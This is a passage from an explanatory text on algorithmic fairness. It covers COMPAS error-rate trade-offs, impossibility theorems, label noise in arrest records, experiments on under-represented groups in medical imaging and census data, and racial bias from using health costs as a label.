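FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − FNR).

This is the precision formula from the first section, solved for the false positive rate (FPR). If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different prevalence, the terms on the right are all equal except p/(1 − p), so the FPRs must differ.

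Suppose a score has a precision of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people. In a group with prevalence 0.5, the score flags 300 of the 500 people who reoffend. Since its precision is 0.6, it also flags 200 of the 500 who do not, an FPR of 40%. In a group with prevalence 0.4, it flags 240 of the 400 people who reoffend and 160 of the 600 who do not, an FPR of 26.7%. A positive prediction is equally reliable in both groups, and the score misses the same share of reoffenders, but someone who does not reoffend is 1.5 times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

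Chouldechova calls ProPublica's findings a "direct consequence" of similar precision and unequal prevalence. That is a little too strong, because the identity requires the groups' error rates to differ but doesn't determine by how much, or which error rate must differ. In the Broward County data, the false positive rate for Black defendants is 1.91 times that for white defendants. This ratio is the product of 1.63 from higher prevalence, 1.38 from a higher true positive rate and 0.85 from slightly better precision among Black defendants.

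The identity leaves three options. A court could require equal precision and equal false positive rates, but the score would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, compared with 28% now. It could require equal precision and equal false negative rates. If both were set at their current values for white defendants, the false positive rate would be 38% for Black defendants, still well above the 23.5% for white defendants. The third option, which Chouldechova thinks preferable in at least some cases, is to equalize both error rates and let precision differ, for example by using a different cut-off for each group. If the error rates for Black defendants matched the current ones for white defendants, precision would be 70% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so a positive prediction would be more likely to be correct for a Black defendant than for a white one.

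### What cannot hold together

When prevalence differs between groups, a yes-or-no classifier cannot have equal precision, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates all at once. Smola and Smola give two exceptions to this impossibility result. One is a classifier with no true positives. The other is a classifier with no false positives, which has a precision of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in every group. Such a classifier could still miss half of the reoffenders in each group, but nobody can predict crime reliably enough to avoid all false positives.

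Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related theorem in 2016 for scores that estimate probabilities. They assume that the score is calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 reoffend. They also assume that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders do too. Under these assumptions, either the groups have equal prevalence or the score is perfect, giving 1 to every reoffender and 0 to everyone else.

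Smola and Smola show that the theorem needs less than calibration. It is enough that each group's average score equals its prevalence. Write m₁ for the average score of reoffenders and m₀ for that of non-reoffenders, the same in both groups. In each group,

p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀.

Subtracting group a's equation from group b's gives

(p_b − p_a) × (1 − m₁ + m₀) = 0.

If the prevalences differ, m₁ − m₀ must be 1. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, m₁ must then be 1 and m₀ must be 0. The theorem therefore still applies to a badly calibrated score if its average in each group equals that group's prevalence.

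Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds. The first section's formula for the share flagged can be rewritten as FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), where p is prevalence. If both error rates are equal across groups but prevalence differs, the shares flagged can match only when TPR equals FPR, as *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) proves. Such a classifier flags reoffenders and non-reoffenders at the same rate, so its flags don't help predict who will reoffend.

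Equal error rates remain possible on their own. Smola and Smola's lower bound describes what happens to a classifier that has them when someone also wants it to flag similar shares of each group:

error ≥ min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − gap in share flagged / gap in prevalence).

Here p is the prevalence in both groups together, and the error is the share of all predictions that are wrong. The formula for the share flagged implies that the gap in that share between the groups equals the gap in prevalence times TPR − FPR. A good classifier has a large TPR − FPR, so it flags the two groups almost as unequally as they reoffend. Narrowing the gap in the share flagged requires a smaller TPR − FPR, which means more errors.

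If two groups of equal size have prevalences of 0.5 and 0.4, the overall prevalence is 0.45. A classifier with the same false positive and false negative rates in both groups that also flags the same share of each is wrong at least 45% of the time, which is no better than predicting that nobody will reoffend. If the shares flagged differ by 5 percentage points, the error is at least 22.5%. At 10 points the bound is zero, because a perfect classifier has equal error rates and flags 50% of one group and 40% of the other. The bound therefore doesn't show that equal error rates by themselves reduce accuracy.

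In Broward County, prevalence differs by 12 points between the two groups, but COMPAS's flag rates differ by 24 points. If a classifier has equal error rates in both groups, its flag rates can't differ by more than prevalence does. COMPAS misclassifies 35% of the defendants in the table. By the bound, a classifier with equal error rates that misclassified no more than 35% would have flag rates at least 3 points apart.

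In practice, the accuracy lost by equalizing error rates depends on how predictable each group is. Smola and Smola searched for the most informative rule with exactly equal error rates on COMPAS and two income datasets, measuring information by the difference between the true positive rate and the false positive rate. In all 30 runs, the rule did as well in the harder-to-predict group as any threshold on the same score could. All of the loss occurred in the easier-to-predict group, where the rule had to discard information.

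### Whether a difference in prevalence is a bias

Pombal and colleagues call prevalence disparity a bias only in the statistical sense. Their example is a city whose districts have different crime rates. People disagree a lot about whether such a difference is also a bias in the everyday sense, and the answer affects which fairness measure is appropriate.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, trace the disagreement to assumptions that researchers rarely state. They distinguish the qualities on which a decision ought to depend, which they call the construct space, from the measurements that stand in for them, the observed space. A parole board might care about a prisoner's propensity to commit crime, for example, and have only a family history of crime to go on. Nobody can observe the construct space, so any claim about it is an assumption.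 Friedler and colleagues describe two, which they call worldviews:

- "What you see is what you get" (WYSIWYG) assumes that the measurements are essentially accurate, so that people who look similar in the records really are similar.
- "We're all equal" (WAE) assumes that the groups hardly differ in the construct space. Large differences in the records must then come from structural bias, meaning that the process of observation distorts the groups relative to each other more than it distorts people within a group.

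*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) applies two worldviews to recidivism labels, where Y is reoffending and Y* is recorded arrest. Under "what you see is what you get" (WYSIWYG), Y* matches Y, so the recorded gap between groups is a real difference in reoffending. Under "we're all equal" (WAE), the groups reoffend at the same rate, P(Y=1 | G=a) = P(Y=1 | G=b), so the whole recorded gap comes from unequal arrest rates for the same crimes.

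Each assumption justifies a different remedy. Friedler and colleagues prove that treating people with similar records similarly is fair under WYSIWYG, and that giving every group the same distribution of decisions is non-discriminatory under WAE. If the groups really do differ, the second procedure discriminates against the group that does better, because its members receive worse decisions than less qualified people in other groups. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) adds that this is not a choice between fairness to individuals and fairness to groups. Equal calibration, for example, compares groups but suits people who trust the records, because it allows outcomes to differ wherever prevalence does.

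The case for taking recorded differences as facts is strongest when the decision is about preventing harm. A judge setting bail needs to know how likely the defendant is to commit a crime, and a crime harms its victim just as much when injustice helped cause it. If defendants with the same score are equally likely to reoffend, one cut-off for everyone treats equal risks equally. Equalizing false positive rates would require a higher cut-off for Black defendants, so the court would jail some white defendants while releasing Black defendants with the same score. There is also some evidence that the records are sound for serious crimes. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that the limited research available suggests unequal law enforcement is not a major factor in arrests for violent crime.

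The opposing case starts from the fact that an arrest depends on the police as well as on the person arrested. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. Lower-level offences make up most arrests, so a score trained on all arrests partly predicts where the police will enforce the law. Friedler and colleagues also give a version of WAE that doesn't depend on the records being wrong. In this version, the groups may truly differ because of circumstances that nobody chose, such as a poor neighbourhood school, and a fair decision should disregard the difference.

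That second reading fits college admissions better than bail. A college may decide that part of its job is to make up for unequal schooling, whereas a bail hearing is meant to protect the public over the next few months. Chouldechova also finds demographic parity hard to justify in recidivism prediction. So the dispute over COMPAS is mostly about how closely arrests track offending. The truth may also lie between the worldviews, since structural bias can exaggerate a difference that is partly real, and then neither remedy is right.

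### Arrest as a noisy record of offending

Both sides in the COMPAS debate treated arrests as a record of who reoffended. Northpointe calculated precision as the share of flagged people who were arrested again. ProPublica counted flagged people who were not arrested again as false positives, though some of them may have committed crimes that the police never solved. Police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, according to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites. If reoffenders in one group escape arrest more often than those in the other, the arrest record has group-dependent label noise, and every fairness figure calculated from it could be wrong.

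Fogliato and colleagues asked how much of this noise would overturn the findings. They call people who reoffended without a new arrest hidden recidivists. The noise level α is the hidden recidivists' share of all white defendants, or P(Y=1 | G=a) − P(Y*=1 | G=a). To keep the main analysis simple, they assume no false arrests and correct records for Black defendants, so α can stand for the extra hidden recidivism among white defendants. They admit that both assumptions are implausible and show how to extend the results to noise in both groups' records. Because they assume nothing about which white defendants are hidden recidivists, the method gives a range of possible values for each measure.

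The analysis first assumes that both groups reoffend at the same rate, as WAE holds. This requires α = 0.12, enough to raise white prevalence from 39% to 51%. Most ways of choosing the hidden recidivists make the disparities in error rates larger, although many people had taken the impossibility results to mean that these disparities are a side effect of unequal prevalence and would disappear with it. COMPAS would still flag 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants, whereas a classifier with equal error rates would flag both groups at the same rate when their prevalence is equal.

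Applying their formulas to ProPublica's counts gives a range of possible error rates. If COMPAS had rated all the hidden recidivists low risk, the white FPR would rise from 23.5% to 29%, closer to the 45% for Black defendants, but the white FNR would rise to 60%, compared with 28% for Black defendants. If it had rated them all medium or high risk, the white FNR would fall to 37%, but the white FPR would drop to 5%. One gap between the groups narrows only when the other widens, and both widen if COMPAS rated between about 23% and 52% of the hidden recidivists medium or high risk. This is plausible because COMPAS gave those ratings to 23% of white defendants without a new arrest and 52% of those with one. The hidden recidivists are recorded in the first group but reoffended like the second, so their rate could well fall somewhere in between.

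The finding that COMPAS is calibrated is more fragile. Flores and colleagues used a logistic regression to predict arrest from the score and race. They found no significant effect of race, which they took as evidence of calibration. If about 100 of the 2,454 white defendants were hidden recidivists (α = 0.04), race would become significant for some choices of those defendants. With about 170 (α = 0.07), race may become significant whichever defendants are hidden. At that level, roughly 15% of white reoffenders would have escaped arrest while no Black reoffender did. White defendants would then reoffend more often than Black defendants with the same score, so the score would be biased against Black defendants by the kind of standard Northpointe itself uses.

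A second test, which compares arrest rates at each score separately, is even more sensitive to hidden recidivists. It shows no sign of miscalibration on the recorded data (p = 0.49), but 20 hidden recidivists are enough to reverse that result if all of them have a score of 8, where the recorded difference was already largest. When Fogliato and colleagues limited how many could be hidden at any one score, the number needed rose to 30. These are worst cases, chosen by an algorithm to overturn the result, and nothing suggests that real hidden recidivists cluster in this way. However, they show that the original result was weak evidence of calibration.

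The AUC also becomes very uncertain. It is about 0.69 for both groups on the recorded labels. For white defendants, the true value could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76 with α = 0.05, and from 0.51 (barely better than guessing) to 0.84 with α = 0.12.

Noise can also make a fair score look unfair. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from the records of people sentenced in Pennsylvania between 2004 and 2006, and it appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. With an α of only 0.03, the score could be calibrated. In the test that compares each score separately, this would require 1,001 hidden recidivists among 31,607 white offenders, which means that only 6.9% of white reoffenders would have had to avoid arrest. If α were above 0.13, the score could be underestimating white risk. An agency that lowered white offenders' scores to correct the apparent bias might then add to a real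 bias against Black offenders.

None of these calculations estimates the actual noise level, which can't be determined from the arrest records. Fogliato and colleagues suggest looking for evidence of it in surveys of self-reported offending and in research on wrongful arrests and convictions. Such evidence could narrow the ranges by showing which kinds of offenders tend to avoid arrest.

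## Chest X-rays and census records: groups missing from the training data

Broward County had thousands of defendants of each race on file, and the dispute was over what their records meant. Many other datasets contain very few members of one group. Many researchers expect a model trained on such data to perform poorly for that group, and they recommend collecting more examples from it. Two experiments seem to give conflicting evidence about whether they are right.

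### Three meanings of under-representation

Some researchers call a group under-represented if it makes up a small share of the data. Others compare that share with the group's share of the population the model will serve, and this section does the same. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) uses separate symbols for the two shares. Women make up 32% of the Adult dataset, a sample from the 1994 US census that researchers use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. If the model is meant for all adults, the data under-represent women, even though 32% is not a tiny share.

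A dataset can also be missing a group's positive examples specifically. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicts biopsy results from photographs of skin lesions. The data include only people who reach a dermatology clinic. Some racial groups have less access to these clinics, which can distort how common the disease appears to be among them.

Only this selective loss changes the group's recorded prevalence, since random removal leaves it the same apart from chance. If 40% of a group have a disease, discarding half of the sick people and none of the healthy ones lowers the figure to 25%, because

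recorded prevalence = s × p / (s × p + 1 − p),

where p is the true prevalence and s is the share of positives that remains. A model trained on these records learns that the group is healthier than it is, and more data collected in the same way won't correct it. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* includes an extreme version. Its researchers trained classifiers for peripheral artery disease on data in which the disease was equally common in both sexes, then two and five times as common in men, and finally absent in women. With the last dataset, any visible sign that a patient is male becomes a clue to disease.

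The two experiments that seem to disagree are both about scarcity without this selective loss.

### Chest X-rays with different mixes of men and women

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, trained a neural network to detect 14 chest diseases. They varied the share of women's X-rays in the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points. The images came from a public US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection of 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients. Women account for 43.5% of the images.

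Each random split contained 48,568 images, whatever the mix, and had equal numbers of positive images of men and women for every disease. Neither the amount of data nor the prevalence could therefore explain a difference between mixes. The researchers used 20 splits and measured the AUC for men and women separately.

Networks trained only on men's chest X-rays did worse on women than networks trained only on women's, and the reverse was true for men. When one sex supplied 25% of the images, the average AUC across the diseases for that sex was still significantly lower than with an even mix. Raising its share above half brought no significant gain. A network trained on equal numbers of images of men and women did as well on women as one trained only on women, although it had half as many images of women. Either the images of men made up for the missing half, or the network already had enough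 images of women.

Two other network designs gave the same pattern, as did CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. The significance tests deserve some caution because the 20 splits reuse the same patients. A very small p-value here means that the drop was consistent from split to split, not that it was large or would occur at another hospital.

### Removing a group from seven datasets

Ceccon and colleagues removed 0%, 20%, 80% or 100% of the disadvantaged group from the training data of five tabular datasets and two image collections, and left the test data unchanged. They repeated each run ten times and did not give the models group membership, G, as an input. The table shows the equal-opportunity gap, which is the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's, for logistic regression on the tabular data and neural networks on the images.

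| Dataset and group removed | Share of original data | 0% removed | 20% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: women | 32% | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Adult: unmarried people | 52% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| COMPAS: Black defendants | 60% | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Crime: communities not classed as white | 42% | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Folktables (employment): people who are not white | 11% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
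| German credit: applicants aged 25 or under | 19% | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| NIH chest X-rays: women | 46% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions): dark skin | 14% | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

(Ceccon and colleagues list white defendants as 60% of the COMPAS data, but by ProPublica's counts that is the share of Black defendants.)

The gap widened significantly in only two of the eight comparisons. For women in Adult, removing records had no effect until every woman was removed. The share of high-earning women whom the model identified then fell from 53% to 41%, or from 54% to 34% with a random forest. Even with 80% of the women removed, more than 2,000 had remained in the training data. Removing all of them may be especially harmful here because one column records whether a person is a husband or a wife. Data on men contain hardly any wives, so a model can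 learn that husbands tend to have high incomes but nothing about wives.

The gap narrowed when unmarried people were left out of the training data. Only 6.7% of them earn more than $50,000, compared with 44.5% of married people. A model trained only on married people therefore predicts high incomes for more unmarried people, including more of those who have them. The same thing probably happened in the Crime data, where a random forest's gap fell from 0.33 to 0.16. The published scores imply that its false positive rate for the removed communities rose by about 7 percentage points relative to the rate for white communities. Equal opportunity ignores false positives, so a model can look fairer because it predicts the favorable outcome too often for the missing group.

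A result of "no change" is also stronger evidence in some rows than in others. The German data have only 1,000 applicants, so a test set of 100 contains about 11 young people with good credit. The gap varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 0.13 with nobody removed) that a change smaller than about 10 points would usually have gone unnoticed. In Folktables, a change of 4 points would probably have been noticeable.

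Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. After 80% removal, the gap in balanced accuracy had grown significantly in both image collections, from −0.01 to 0.01 in the X-rays and from −0.01 to 0.04 in the skin photographs. The gap had not changed significantly in any of the tabular datasets.

The two teams' results agree in direction on the X-rays they both used. When Ceccon and colleagues removed all the women, the true positive rate fell from 44% to 39% for women and from 46% to 45% for men. Their training set also shrank by almost half, whereas Larrazabal and colleagues replaced the missing women with men. The teams still disagree about how much a drop of this size matters and whether X-rays are typical.

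### When a group's share matters

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell odd from even in images of red and green digits. The share of red digits in the training data barely affected accuracy on them, because a red seven has the same shape as a green one. But accuracy on digits below five changed a lot with their share, because the shape of a seven doesn't help the network recognize a two.

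One proposed explanation is that a group's share of the training data matters when the model represents people with the same label differently in the two groups. A neural network turns each input X into a list of numbers, Z, before making its prediction. If P(Z | Y, G=a) and P(Z | Y, G=b) are almost equal, the model can learn the same thing from either group's examples. If they differ, it needs examples from both. This difference is class-conditional disparity measured on Z instead of X.

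They also prove a bound. Let ε be the largest difference between the groups, among people with the same label, in the probability that Z falls in any given set of values. Train the final layer of the network on two datasets that differ only in their mix of groups. Then

change in the group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy.

The idea is that each of the two models has an accuracy on the group within ε of its accuracy on everyone. This step works for ordinary accuracy if prevalence is equal across groups, and for balanced accuracy even if it isn't. The equal-prevalence condition matters for data like Adult, where removing unmarried people also changes how common high incomes appear to be.

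In real data, changing a group's share of the training set had effects ranging from none to a loss of almost 10% in accuracy. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any, but a skin-lesion model did much worse on images from one source when its data had none from there. The difference between groups in Z, the model's internal representation, predicted which groups would be sensitive to their share, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.93 when the researchers retrained whole networks. Scarcity in the original training data, poor initial accuracy and an uneven mix of labels, which are common explanations, did not predict it. When the researchers forced the groups' representations closer together, sensitivity also fell, though it was already small. For two large radiology models, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect,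 while balancing by the angle or type of X-ray raised accuracy by about 3 points.

The number of people who remain matters too. Rolf and colleagues model a group's error as

error ≈ σ² × m^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ,

where m is the number of training examples from the group, n is the total from all groups, and δ is the error that no amount of data removes. (Here p is an exponent, not prevalence.) The first term describes what the model can learn only from the group itself, and the second what it can learn from anyone.

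In Rolf and colleagues' fit for women in Adult, the first term barely changes with the number of women. Cutting that number from 5,000 to 500, while keeping the total constant, would raise the predicted error by only about 0.02 percentage points. For detecting skin cancer in patients aged 55 or over, the second term is practically zero, so adding younger patients doesn't help. Cutting the number of older patients from 4,000 to 800 would lower the AUC by about 0.027. Rolf and colleagues warn that the fitted values are uncertain. The Adult formula also applies only to groups of at least 50, so it doesn't cover removing all the women, which was the only case where leaving out women did harm in that dataset.

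The same model implies that a scarce group should often have more than its proportional share of the training data, because an extra example reduces error more where there are few. If each group's error is inversely proportional to its number of examples and the two groups are equally hard to learn, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply 25% of the data. This split minimizes the average error for the whole population, not just for the minority.

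The two experiments also used different measures. Larrazabal and colleagues compared women's AUC under one mix with their AUC under another. Ceccon and colleagues compared the disadvantaged group with the advantaged one at a fixed threshold. A smaller training set can worsen performance equally for both groups and leave the gap between them unchanged, and a shift in scores can change the gap without affecting either group's AUC.

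In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of the second kind when they tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. No model had a significant racial gap in AUC at either hospital, but at one of them 107 models had a significant racial gap in false positives, typically 12 per 100 healthy X-rays. The racial group with the fewest false positives often also had the most missed disease. Training the underlying image networks on equal numbers from each racial category left the gap about the same, although the final classifiers still used the original mix. A hospital could try a different threshold for each group before it collects more data.

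### Later evidence on medical images

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, repeated the X-ray experiment with one image per patient, because some patients in the NIH collection had as many as 184. They too found that the training mix affects accuracy for each sex, strongly for some diseases, but it didn't explain the gap between the sexes. On the NIH images, networks detected a collapsed lung better in men even after training only on women, while on CheXpert they did better on women.

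Anatomy is probably not the main cause, because the gap was not in the same direction in both collections. Cropping out the breasts, which can obscure the lungs, did not close it. Networks trained on either collection had a large gap only when tested on the NIH images, so the cause probably lies in those images or their labels. A program had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and Weng and colleagues found signs that it often labeled sick patients as healthy.

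Results for skin lesions are similarly mixed. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) built training sets with controlled proportions of each sex and age group. The accuracy gaps between the sexes came mainly from imbalance in the training data, but classification was most accurate for younger patients whatever the mix. More data on older patients would therefore not be enough to close the age gap.

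Studies that only compare existing groups are harder to interpret. The groups differ in age, illness and equipment as well as in number, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of scarcity. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that accuracy closely follows each group's share of the data, and that a model did better on men in three collections, including the NIH one. But *CLARiTy* (2025) reports a sex gap in AUC of 0.003 or less for a newer model on the official NIH test images. In *FairLLaVA* (2026), models that write X-ray reports almost always did best on Black patients, although there were fewer than half as many of them as white patients.

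Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers have "overemphasized" under-representation in training data. Their results support this for random, partial shortages in tabular data, where most of what a model learns from one group also applies to the other. In the bank's fraud data, for example, shrinking a randomly assigned group had no effect on average. Wrong labels also did more harm in their tests. Flipping the labels of a fifth of high-earning women widened the gap in the Adult dataset as much as removing every woman. But the conclusion is too broad for images, or for any group whose input data differ from those of other groups.

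Ceccon and colleagues warn against treating their findings as "a blanket justification to neglect inclusion efforts". Alloula and colleagues also warn that organizations could misuse such results to avoid paying for data on marginalized groups. Ceccon and colleagues recommend using scarce, carefully labelled records for testing first, and only then for training.

### Too few people to test on

Scarcity harms evaluation even when it does no harm to the model. The standard error of a measured true positive rate, the typical distance between it and the true value, is

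√(TPR × (1 − TPR) / number of positives).

With 40 positives and a true positive rate of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 40) = 0.063, or about 6 percentage points. A 95% range runs from roughly 68% to 92%, so the group's actual rate could be much lower than the rest of the population's, or higher. Reducing the standard error to 2 points requires 400 positives. If 2% of the group has the condition, finding 400 positives means testing 20,000 of its members.

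As in the fraud experiments, chance can create gaps between groups on which a model performs equally well. Lotfinia and colleagues calculated that chance alone would typically produce a racial gap of 0.046 in AUC at the hospital with the larger racial gap in false positives. The typical observed gap was 0.060, below the threshold of about 0.082 needed to distinguish a gap from chance. The absence of significant gaps therefore does not rule out real ones.

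Counting several images of one patient as separate people makes it more likely that a test will find a gap between groups where none exists. Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the recorded races among patients, so that any racial gap was due to chance. When they tested by counting images, the gap in false positives was still significant 52% of the time, instead of the expected rate of about 5%. When they resampled whole patients, it was significant 5% of the time.

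Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. If a model rejects half of all applicants, it would reject all four members of a group by chance one time in 16, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. For a group of five, the chance is one in 32, which is below the threshold. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this kind of limit for groups of different sizes.

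In simulations from *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected the same built-in 15-point gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating a group without a significant gap as unresolved, not as fairly treated. If someone suspects harm to a very small group, it advises looking at other evidence, such as which features the model uses and how the organization makes decisions.

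## Health-care costs as a measure of illness: labels wrong for one group

More examples of a group help a model only if their labels are right. The best-known case of wrong labels comes from US hospitals, many of which run care-management programs that give patients with complex health problems dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programs are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that one of the most widely used tools gave Black patients the same scores as much healthier white patients.

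The data included the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, as well as their insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results. The algorithm used a year of claims data, covering diagnoses, procedures, medications, costs, age and sex but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its program and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

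At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same score.

The algorithm did, however, predict costs with little bias between the groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The algorithm could still underestimate Black patients' illness because they cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the data had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues considered other explanations for the gap, such as transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of the health system and doctors' biases.

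A model that predicts cost accurately can still treat equally sick patients unfairly. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $3,000 of care a year for a white patient and $2,400 for a Black patient, and the program admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $12,000. Even if the model predicts every patient's cost perfectly, the program will admit white patients with four conditions but Black patients only if they have at least five.

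### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models, again without using race, and changed only the label. The table describes the patients each model put in the top 3%.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
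| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. But the models differed little in how well they predicted either outcome, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy might have thought the choice of label hardly mattered.

The paper's abstract gives a larger effect, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, but this comes from a simulation, not a retrained model. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used people's actual health in the year the score was meant to forecast, which no algorithm could have known, and it never brought in a sicker white patient from below the threshold.

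The hospital consulted doctors about most of the candidates, so they could have corrected the scores, but they did so only slightly, if at all. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the paper's test suggests that the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same groups would have given 26.9%.

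The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, its Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than its white patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

On October 25, 2019, the day the paper was published, New York's health commissioner and financial regulator wrote to UnitedHealth Group about the product, Impact Pro. According to Government Technology, they told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reported UnitedHealth's reply that the study had validated its model as "highly predictive of cost". The model did predict cost well, but the regulators objected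 to using cost as a measure of need.

Later researchers have used the case to test ways of choosing labels. A 2025 paper, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, compares how easily a model can learn from each group's data. Among patients rated high-risk, this ease of learning differed significantly between Black and white patients when the model predicted costs, but not when it predicted chronic conditions.

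### Mistakes, slanted mistakes and poor stand-ins

A label can be wrong for several reasons. If a clerk mistypes one diagnosis in a hundred, regardless of the patient, the errors are random noise. More data usually makes up for them because they follow no pattern a model could learn. Label bias occurs when, for example, doctors often miss a disease in women. More records from the same doctors would repeat the pattern, but a second expert could find the mistakes by re-examining the patients.

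The hospital's cost data had neither problem. Every bill may have been correct. The bias appeared only when someone used Y*, the cost of a patient's care, in place of Y, the patient's need for it. Fixing a poor stand-in requires a different label, because correcting errors in the existing one would not remove the bias. The categories can overlap, as they do when arrests are used to measure offending.

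### How a wrong label reaches a prediction

The cost algorithm reproduced a racial gap without having race as an input. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, explain when this can happen by splitting a prediction into two parts:

P(Y*=1 | X) = P(Y*=1 | X, G=a) × P(G=a | X) + P(Y*=1 | X, G=b) × P(G=b | X).

A model trained on the recorded labels estimates the left-hand side. If a person's features show that they belong to group b, P(G=b | X) is close to 1, and the prediction depends almost entirely on group b's labels, including the wrong ones. If the features carry no information about the group, the two probabilities are just the groups' shares of the data. The two groups' labels then have the same weights in everyone's prediction, so group a's correct labels partly offset group b's wrong ones.

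Suppose that a quarter of the sick people in group b, chosen at random, are labelled "healthy", and that group b accounts for 30% of all sick people. The model flags anyone whose estimated chance of disease is above 50%. If it can't tell the groups apart, every estimate is too low by 0.25 × 0.3, or 7.5%. Someone with a true chance of 60% gets an estimate of 55.5%, and the model still flags them. If it can identify group b perfectly, estimates for that group are 25% too low and estimates for group a are correct. Someone in group b with a true chance of 60% then gets an estimate of 45%, and the model doesn't flag them.

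If more than half of the sick people in group b are labeled healthy, a model that can identify the group will flag nobody in it, because even someone who is certainly sick gets an estimated probability of illness below 50%. But the ranking of people within each group doesn't change, so a hospital that checked only the AUC for each group might see nothing wrong.

The same reasoning applies to the cost label. A model given only patients' illnesses must predict the same cost for equally ill patients. Adding past bills lets a model distinguish patients who get treatment from those who go without. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, tested this on a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They trained two models to predict cost, one with all 150 available features and one with only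 the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. At every program size, selecting patients with the smaller model enrolled more of those who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. It also enrolled more Black patients.

This contradicts the common advice to give a model as much information as possible. Let D be the amount by which the extra features change a person's prediction. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' main theorem then simplifies to

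change in mean squared error = E[D²] − 2 × E[D × Y],

where E means the average over everyone and the error is the distance from the true label Y. If the recorded labels contain only random noise, E[D × Y] equals E[D²], so the extra features reduce the error by E[D²]. If D has nothing to do with the truth, or moves predictions in the wrong direction, E[D × Y] is zero or negative and the extra features make the model worse. It will still look better on the recorded labels, so the usual tests favor the wrong model. To calculate E[D × Y] a developer needs true labels for at least a sample of people, or else an assumption about how the recorded labels came about.

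### Flipping labels on purpose

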